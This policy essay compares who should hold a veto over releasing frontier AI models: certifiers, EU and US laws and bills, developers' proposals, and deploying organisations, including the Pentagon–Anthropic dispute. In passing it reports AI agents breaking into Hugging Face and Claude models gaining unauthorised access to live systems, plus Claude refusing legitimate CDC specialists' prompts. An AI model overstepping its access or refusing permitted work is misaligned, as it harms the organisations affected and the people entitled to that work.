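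Under Article 43 of the Act, companies assess their own systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and most of the other sensitive uses that the Act lists. The main exception is biometrics, which includes systems that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. A company may assess such a system itself if it has fully applied officially recognised technical standards. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority takes the notified body's place. AI used as a safety component in a product such as a lift follows that product's existing inspection rules.

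Where the Act requires a notified body, that body's refusal to certify a system blocks its sale in the EU. The refusal is not always final, because the company can appeal and a national authority can temporarily allow a system onto the market without an assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security. Under self-assessment, a company that finds a problem with its own system must fix it before selling the system, but no outsider has to confirm the fix.

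According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Tern's developer could release it in Europe as a general-purpose model without any conformity assessment, because that requirement applies to high-risk systems. A company that used Tern to build a tool for reading job applicants' emotions would need an assessment if the tool were legal, but the Act bans most such tools at work. The European veto therefore comes after the underlying model's release and can't prevent misuse by people with direct access to it.

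Vietnam appears to go further. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's survey of recent legislation, reports that Vietnam requires high-risk systems to undergo conformity assessment, audits and independent testing before deployment, and again after significant changes.

### What American states have enacted

California's SB 813 gives private inspectors official standing but doesn't require anyone to use them. The governor approved it on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also decide how to suspend or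 end a designation, taking into account factors such as conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in the state. Tern could fail an IVO's assessment and still go on sale the same day. Customers might never find out, because IVOs must report each year on their methods, governance and funding but not on who failed. A court may, however, consider an audit as evidence if the system later causes harm.

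Connecticut has also chosen a voluntary pilot scheme. A negative finding there cannot keep a model off the market if its developer never agreed to take part.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier AI. From 1 January 2028, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. According to Cooley, the auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, examines its internal controls, identifies material deviations and recommends improvements where appropriate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also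 receive the report.

The Illinois auditor examines a company's compliance and does not clear individual models for release. If Tern went on sale in February, the auditor might not examine the procedures behind it until the following winter, and even a damning report would not take it off the market. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just large enough to need an audit, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Developers may worry more about disclosure than about fines, since Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits.

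The Illinois audit covers a large developer's internal use of its own models, which a release certificate does not. The Act, available on the Illinois General Assembly's website, requires the developer's safety framework to deal with catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's agents did something close to this before they reached Hugging Face. An auditor in Illinois will have to consider whether a company has procedures for such cases, but can't order the company to stop using the model.

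### Private inspectors and public choices

A certifier with a veto would decide how much risk the public should bear without having been elected to do so. Hadfield and Clark make a similar complaint about the industry bodies that write technical standards. One of their examples is a 2021 document from the International Organization for Standardization that sets out statistical measures of bias in AI. Judges, juries and regulators decide discrimination cases by weighing legal concepts against the facts, and unlike the engineers who write statistical standards, they are ultimately accountable to the public.

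Hadfield and Clark's answer is to let governments choose the outcomes and private regulators choose the methods. Each country would still decide which regulators to license. In one of their examples, a country refuses to license a facial recognition regulator that relies on panels of human reviewers, while other countries accept it. This division of labour is convincing for road accidents, which a government can count, but much less so for rare catastrophes. Governments can't wait until there have been enough biological attacks to compare the regulators' records, so the expert agency has to decide what "high confidence" means, and therefore how much risk is acceptable. That can be legitimate if the agency answers to the public, but the certifier's authority then comes entirely from the agency that licenses it.

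This objection largely doesn't apply to California because its IVOs have no power over anyone. But SB 813 sets criteria for the auditors without specifying outcomes for the AI systems, and applicants propose their own benchmarks. If the legislature later made an IVO's approval compulsory without first stating the results it wanted, private bodies would decide how much danger Californians should accept.

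### The burden on new companies

Certification tends to favour companies that are already large. They can spread the cost of secure data centres, testing staff and lawyers over many products, and they can survive a refusal that might bankrupt a start-up. *Certified Safe* admits that its process could be prohibitively burdensome for small or new firms. Under its proposal, the board's involvement in a project depends partly on the applicant's maturity and experience with the process, so a newcomer can expect closer scrutiny than OpenAI would for a similar model. Established companies may also help shape the standards. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, though it also lists start-ups among those the agency may consult.

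The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and most would fall below the revenue threshold for the Illinois audit. But a fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as training methods improve. *Certified Safe* notes that by late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Dangerous abilities may eventually appear in models below the threshold, and lowering it to catch them would cover the small firms the exemption protects.

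Published guidance might help more. The FAA explains how applicants can show that they meet its common requirements, and *Certified Safe* proposes that the AI agency do the same. The largest developers would probably apply first and pay to work out the early tests, which later applicants could copy. *Certified Safe* also mentions subsidies for smaller organisations. Hadfield and Clark would instead rely on competition among private regulators to lower the price of inspection, but that requires enough developers to keep several regulators in business, and there would be fewer if certification drove small developers out of the market.

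## The view that a public authority should be able to block release

Stopping a company from selling its product is an act of coercion. Under one bill now in Congress, a developer that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could spend ten years in prison. Supporters of a public veto argue that only a body answerable to the public should hold this power, which rules out a private certifier, even though it may worry about its reputation. If a public official makes a bad decision, voters can remove the government that appointed the official, legislators can summon the official to explain, and a court can overturn the decision.

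The decision is also partly political. That bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Testers might estimate how much Tern would help someone attack a power grid, and perhaps how many patients it would help, but weighing one against the other is a choice for the people who would bear the risk. A government represents those people, however imperfectly. It may also have secret intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon.

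Private evaluators would still do most of the testing, so the authority would not need to match the developer's technical staff. The evaluators would report their findings, and the authority would decide how to respond and how much danger the public should accept. The main proposals of 2026 differ on how far the authority may depart from those findings and whether it can act before a model goes on sale.

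### Anthropic's options for an agency

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations to governments. The proposed rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

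Anthropic presents the power to block models as one possible approach and suggests that governments could start with a lighter one. Under this lighter approach, an agency would read the developers' and evaluators' reports and could act if it found any of four violations.

1. The developer has not completed and published the required risk reports, evaluations or system cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and test results).
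2. The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines for releasing models with poorly controlled risks, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use.

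Anthropic also lists safeguards against an overbearing agency, which legislators could combine. Under court enforcement, the agency would have to sue and persuade a judge. If a catastrophe were imminent, the case could move faster, or temporary measures could take effect immediately and lapse unless a court upheld them. Under limited discretion, the agency could act only on the four violations, never on its own assessment of a model's risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge any remedy through expedited judicial review.

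Limited discretion would give the evaluator much of the veto. Suppose the agency's scientists believe that Tern could help someone design a pathogen, but the developer and a competent evaluator with good access have both found the risk acceptable. The agency could block release only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified, conflicted or short of access. A developer's honest report could also count against it under the fourth violation, which gives the developer a reason to play down the risks.

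Tern would not have to wait for approval either. Its system card would come out when it went on sale, and the fourth violation concerns models that people are already using. The ban would apply to the developer's next model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's plan to the FAA's testing of aircraft, with a government able to block or reverse deployments that fail. The comparison makes the plan sound stricter than it is, because an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has approved it. On 30 November, Amodei requested a power to halt development, which would go considerably further.

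### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed IVO to audit whether they followed their safety frameworks, assess whether those frameworks were adequate, and report to CAISI. Federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions to force developers that broke the transparency rules to comply. The summary lists no power to hold back a model because it is dangerous.

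The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill moves licensing from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It requires an IVO only for "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

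An IVO would have to report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, identifying weaknesses and recommending corrections. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether it considers that enough. If the IVO concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report again within a week. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

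Attorneys general could seek an injunction against a developer that violated its duties under the bill. Most of these duties are procedural, such as hiring an IVO, opening records to it and answering its reports. The bill's list of violations does not include rejecting an IVO's advice, although later regulations might make some corrections compulsory. An injunction could still stop a release indirectly, because large developers must comply with their own published safety frameworks. If Tern's developer had promised not to release a model above a certain level of risk and was about to do so, an attorney general could ask a court to enforce the promise. The developer might avoid this by rewriting the framework first, if the new version met federal minimum requirements and the developer published a justification within 30 days.

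The bill's direct veto is an emergency order that lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, through means such as a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model escaping control.

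Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order against Tern on 1 March. The order requires only a preliminary determination of risk, and the Secretary may skip advance notice if the danger is too imminent to allow it. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and if it asks on that day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep Tern off the market after that, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a fresh finding. Until the final order is issued, courts may review the provisional one only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington may then overturn the final order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a test that leaves the Secretary considerable room for error.

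None of this is law. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan instead outlined a revision that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The revision would also let states keep stricter laws, whereas the July bill would override state rules on frontier AI audits and incident reporting. The revision's full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

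*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes on 3 January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

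### OpenAI's proposal and the stricter alternatives

OpenAI would give the government a large role in testing AI models but no power to block their release. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (3 June 2026) calls for CAISI to become the main federal institution for frontier AI safety and for mandatory evaluation of the most capable models. But it specifies that CAISI should recommend mitigations and "not … approve or block deployments", in a passage reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

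Mandatory advice has some force. The government would learn what a model can do, and a developer that released Tern against written federal advice would have trouble pleading ignorance after an accident. But advice would do least to restrain a developer willing to take that risk.

OpenAI's position may have changed since then. On 9 September it called for binding national rules. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes this as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests. The phrase could mean that a model must take a test before release or that it must pass one, and only the second would be a veto. The Reuters account in The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national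 AI safety rules* mentions testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, but does not mention gates.

Other members of Congress want the government to test AI systems before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years. Government facilities would test high-risk systems in isolation before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

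### Powers that governments already have

The European Commission can already act against general-purpose models such as Tern. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it may ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The evidence can come from the Commission's AI Office, outside experts it appoints, or a scientific panel that can send it formal warnings. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open talks with the developer. If the developer offers commitments in those talks, the Commission can make them binding.

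This is a stronger power over Tern than the notified bodies have, because it applies to the underlying model. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release Tern, and the Commission would normally learn of a fault only after Europeans had begun using the model. The Commission is not known to have restricted any model in the first four months.

The voluntary American reviews take place before release but lack the legal force of the European power. They are not known to have stopped a release, though the government's request delayed the general release of GPT-5.6. The June directive against Anthropic used export controls instead and applied to models already on sale.

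| Scheme | Who finds the fault | Who decides | What they must show | Does release wait? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, with all its safeguards | Developer or independent evaluator; the agency checks their reports | A court, when the agency sues | One of four listed violations | Not for a first model; a ban can hold back later ones | Expedited judicial review |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed IVO or public officials | A court, when an attorney general sues | A breach of the developer's duties | No | Higher courts |
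| FRONTIER Act, injunction | IVO, auditor or public officials | A court, when an attorney general sues | A breach of the developer's duties, including its own framework | No, unless the court orders it | Higher courts |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | IVO or the Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Only while an order is in force | Departmental hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
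| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI | Developer | Nothing, since CAISI only advises | Not for CAISI's approval | None needed |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, appointed experts or scientific panel | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No | EU courts |
| US voluntary review | Federal reviewers | Formally, the developer | No published standard | Up to 30 days before partners get access, if the developer agrees | None |

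### Political misuse

A government could use a veto to punish a company it dislikes or to protect one it favours. The FRONTIER Act gives the emergency power to a single political appointee, the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who is expected to have expertise in the subject, but can issue an order over that official's objection. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chip exports. The inquiry may find nothing, but if the bill became law while he held office, he would decide whether companies that buy Nvidia's chips could release their models.

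The best reply is that the US government already blocks models, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the June directive. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to appear at a hearing, show the developer all the information behind an order, and prove there that adequate evidence supported it. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. These orders would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

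That last clause is narrower than it looks. An official could cite another ground, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners, so the bill might not have prevented the June directive. A provisional order may also keep a model off the market for six weeks before a judge can examine the facts, long enough to seriously harm a company. Anthropic's version with court enforcement protects developers better, since the agency must normally persuade a judge before anything happens.

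These safeguards do little to stop a government from favoring developers allied with it. An IVO must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, but the Secretary need only consider the referral. Trahan's office offered a partial answer for the earlier draft in its *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act*, which said that state attorneys general would share enforcement so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The FRONTIER Act lets states share enforcement through injunctions and penalties but gives them no role in emergency orders. A president's allies could therefore release a dangerous model if they had broken no other duty and the Secretary chose not to act.

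### Delay

Opponents of public approval fear that officials will delay harmless models while foreign rivals release theirs. Officials have more to fear from clearing a dangerous model than from refusing a safe one, because a wrongful refusal is hard to detect. The objection applies fully to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Jayapal's charter, which require testing before release. Deadlines could limit delays, but only if the law also settles what happens when an agency misses one. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked agency will clear models it has not examined, and if it counts as refusal, the deadline does not protect developers.

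Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act largely avoid the problem because they let developers release first, but the authority may then act too late. If the developer published Tern's weights on a Monday and an IVO recognised the danger on Wednesday, copies of Tern would still be running all over the world even if the IVO met its 72-hour deadline and the Secretary signed an order that night.

Several supporters of the FRONTIER Act's general approach want the government to act sooner. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly objects that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events. Trahan's November revision appears to respond to this criticism. An official who could order better safeguards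 early might not need to ban the model later. Such an order would work best before release, but the published outlines leave unclear whether it would come that early.

### Whether the government knows enough

CAISI's appropriation is $15 million a year, according to the FAQ from Trahan's office. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts above normal government salaries. Even that total of $300 million would be 3 per cent of the $10 billion that a developer must spend on AI over three years to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. The later bill has no comparable funding section, but it would let the Under Secretary charge developers for the cost of registering them.

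The usual answer is that the government can rely on the evaluators' expertise. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for licensing IVOs to judge each developer's framework instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The Under Secretary, advised by panels of experts on particular risks, could revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete.

Someone in government must still be able to tell a good evaluation from a bad one. The bill helps by letting the Under Secretary order a further assessment at any time, including one meant to reproduce an IVO's findings. But if two IVOs disagreed about Tern, officials would have to work out which was right, possibly within days and under legal pressure from the developer. That would be very hard without government scientists who had tested similar models. Anthropic's framework recommends building that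 capacity in government, so that a public agency could eventually carry out the evaluations itself. If legislators also adopted limited discretion, they would have to decide whether the agency's own tests counted as an independent evaluation. If they did not count, the agency's scientists could find a catastrophic flaw in Tern and have no power to act on it.

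## The view that the deploying organisation should decide

Supporters of deployer control argue that the organisation using a model should make the final decision. Developers, certifiers and public authorities all judge a model before anyone knows exactly what each customer will do with it. The hospital, bank or government agency that uses the model knows which patients or clients it will affect, which staff will check its output, and what happens if nobody does. The organisation also authorises the use and has to explain itself if something goes wrong.

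Wang (2026) argues for this view at length in *Final Authority in AI Governance*. He focuses mainly on AI agents that act for an organisation by sending files, changing software or granting access to accounts. A developer can train an agent to refuse obviously unsafe transfers, but if the agent is about to send documents to an outside law firm, only the organisation knows whether it has approved the firm, whether the account is corporate or personal, and whether anyone cleared those documents for that case. Wang calls the danger of leaving such decisions to developers "authority without consequence".

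A minor incident from 2025 supports his point about context. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some prompts from specialists doing their jobs because its restrictions were designed for the general public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

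### Wang's comparison

Wang rates control by developers, whom he calls providers, and control by deployers on six criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Developer control | Deployer control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does the party that decides bear the consequences? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can it distinguish actions that look alike but differ in their setting? | Moderate | Strong |
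| Runtime portability | Do the controls still work when an organisation uses several vendors' systems? | Weak | Strong |
| Evidentiary closure | Does each decision leave a record that would survive later scrutiny? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can the party see dangerous capabilities early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does the arrangement avoid giving more power to a few companies? | Weak | Strong |

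Despite the lopsided score, Wang limits the deployer's veto to particular actions within its own organisation. He leaves the veto over releasing a dangerous capability, or connecting it to dangerous tools, to the developer or another authority upstream. He also accepts that a developer may deserve an emergency veto over a catastrophic deployment. Where there are risks at both levels, he recommends "layered dual control", with a separate decision at each.

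The ratings are Wang's own judgments, based on a comparison of public documents, company statements and surveys. He did not measure whether organisations with more authority over their AI systems have fewer accidents. His choice of criteria also favours his conclusion. Portability and good records depend more on an organisation's software than on who has the final say, and a hospital whose approvals are scattered across emails and system logs would hardly deserve a "strong" rating for either. They are the strengths of Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, an architecture from earlier work that Wang recommends. It attaches the approval and the evidence for each AI action to a single portable record. He acknowledges that his closeness to this system may bias him towards it.

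Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. He takes this as a reason to give deployers more authority, but it also suggests that many of them would struggle to use that authority. He also finds that official guidance in the United States, Singapore and Japan puts much of the responsibility for AI on the organisations that use it, while the EU puts more of it on developers. But an organisation can be responsible for using a system carefully without having the final say over what the system may do.

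### What a deployer can do today

Any deployer can refuse to buy a system or make certification a condition of purchase. A large hospital group in California, for example, could buy only from developers whose systems had been audited under the state's voluntary scheme. The US government already requires security certification. Claude needed authorisation under a federal cloud security programme before it could handle certain sensitive but unclassified work, and Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a clearance for classified projects. Neither procedure certified that the model itself was safe.

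A deployer can also test a system on its own data or allow only some of the system's functions. For example, a hospital might let Tern draft letters to patients but not send them.

A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can delay an update for as long as it likes. Delaying is harder if the hospital uses the developer's hosted service, because the developer may replace the model. The hospital then needs a contract that keeps the old version available while it tests the new one.

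According to Wang's summary, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act makes the deployer of a high-risk system responsible for how it uses the system, for assigning people to oversee it, for monitoring it and for keeping its logs. The developer specifies the oversight measures, and the deployer decides how to organise its staff and resources to carry them out. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, these duties are not yet in force. A hospital can turn a product down without Article 26, but the article should ensure that someone monitors any product the hospital accepts.

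Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and want any company that uses AI systems in its decisions to name the person who can stop those systems. They also want the company either to show that this person has used or tested the stop, or to admit that nobody has. An overseer who has never tried to switch a system off may discover in an emergency that the department can no longer work without it.

### A certified system and the wrong patients

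A hospital can be right to refuse a system that a certifier was right to pass. In an invented example, a company uses Tern to build a system that looks for lung cancer in chest scans. The certifier allows false alarms in at most 10 per cent of patients without cancer. The system wrongly flags 5 per cent of patients with clear lungs and 40 per cent of those with old scars from breathing in dust, because the scars resemble tumours.

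The certifier tests the system at large city hospitals, where 20 in every 1,000 cancer-free patients have such scars. The system raises 8 false alarms among those 20 patients and 49 among the other 980, or 57 in all, and passes.

A hospital in a former mining district then tries the system on its own past scans, whose outcomes it already knows. Here 300 in every 1,000 cancer-free patients have scars. The system raises 120 false alarms among them and 35 among the other 700, or 155 in total. It performs exactly as well on each type of patient as it did in the city, but the hospital refuses to use it because doing so would send nearly three times as many healthy people for further scans and biopsies.

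The hospital could instead use the system only for patients without scars, and would then get about 50 false alarms per 1,000. It could have foreseen the problem if the certifier had published separate results for patients with scars. A public authority that refused the system would have done no better than the certifier, because the city hospitals would have lost a useful product.

Local tests are much less reliable for rare errors. If the certifier found that the system misses 6 per cent of cancers, a hospital testing it on 50 past scans with confirmed cancers should expect three misses. If the system misses six, the hospital may suspect that it is worse for its patients, but six or more misses would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the certifier's figure were right for those patients. A small clinic with a handful of confirmed cases would learn almost nothing about the miss rate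 and would have to rely on the certificate.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought Anthropic over who had the final say over military uses of Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

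In autumn 2025, while negotiating a new deployment, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, called these concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" the department.

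Both sides can find support in Wang's scheme. The Pentagon was the deployer, and it authorises and answers for military operations. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said the exceptions he wanted "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". This looks like a case for Wang's dual control, but Wang does not explain who should prevail when the two levels disagree.

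Normally neither the supplier nor the customer has to give in, because either can refuse the deal. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. If the dispute had ended there, each side would have exercised a veto over its own part in the deal.

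The Pentagon went beyond refusing to buy from Anthropic and tried to stop others from buying too. Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, or to label it a national security risk. On 27 February, he chose the label and forbade defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

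Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor, but ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who argued that the law was not meant for "a contractor's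 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

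The two rulings concern different ways a developer can limit a customer's use of its model. The California court found that Anthropic's usage policy for the military was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the Pentagon could have ignored the policy if it was willing to break its contract. The Washington majority was more concerned with restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the department considered authorised. A deployer can have the legal right to order an action and still depend on a model that its developer has trained to refuse. Switching vendors does not remove that dependence, because the next developer also trains its model.

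### What a deployer's refusal leaves untouched

The Pentagon's refusal did not stop the rest of the government from using Claude. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that on 27 October Anthropic announced discounted access for agencies in all three federal branches and for state and local governments. Anthropic estimates that about 500 government organisations in the United States use the model. This result is sensible when a buyer's objection concerns its own needs, as in the mining district. But a buyer's refusal does not protect against criminals, who could still subscribe to the same model.

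A very large customer has more influence, because losing its business might persuade a developer to change the model for everyone. Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. However, the Pentagon was using its buying power to get restrictions removed. Customers who want a more capable or obedient model can put the same pressure on a developer as customers who want a safer one, and the cautious customers may not be the larger ones.

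Deployers also rarely see evidence of catastrophic risk. A hospital testing a cancer detector has no reason to check whether the underlying model can help someone design a pathogen, and probably lacks the staff to do it. Wang concedes that developers may be the only ones able to detect some dangers in time, and wants them to disclose more to their customers. But he cites evidence that they are disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

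Declining to buy an AI system does not always protect an organisation from it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems.

Even when the deployer decides, others may suffer most of the harm. Wang's principle that whoever bears the consequences should decide works well for a company that lets an agent change its own software. It works less well in a hospital, where the patient bears the consequences of a missed tumour, although the threat of a lawsuit gives the hospital some reason to care. It works worst for mass surveillance, where the people under surveillance would bear the consequences and took no part in the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic.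 The Pentagon could reply that it answers to a government those people elected, but that government would also be watching them.

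## How the location of the veto changes which systems are released

The number of approvals a system needs also affects what reaches the public, whoever holds the veto. Before a rocket launch, a controller asks every station in turn, and as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A novelist, by contrast, needs only one publisher to accept her manuscript.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares a hierarchy, in which every reviewer must approve a project, with a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough. The reviewers are honest but fallible, and they tell each other only whether they think a project is good or bad. Suppose each reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with the lower probability p₂. In a hierarchy of two reviewers, both approve a good project with probability p₁² and a bad one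 with probability p₂². In a polyarchy, at least one of them approves a good project with probability p₁(2 − p₁) and a bad one with probability p₂(2 − p₂), both higher than in the hierarchy. With the same reviewers and projects, the hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but loses more good ones.

A certifier's veto turns the release of an AI system into a hierarchy, since the developer and the certifier must both agree.

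### One hundred candidate systems

In an invented example, developers have 100 systems ready for release, of which 10 are unsafe. Every reviewer, whether developer or certifier, clears 30 per cent of unsafe systems and refuses 5 per cent of safe ones. Reviewers make their mistakes independently. The results are averages over many such batches, so they include fractions of a system.

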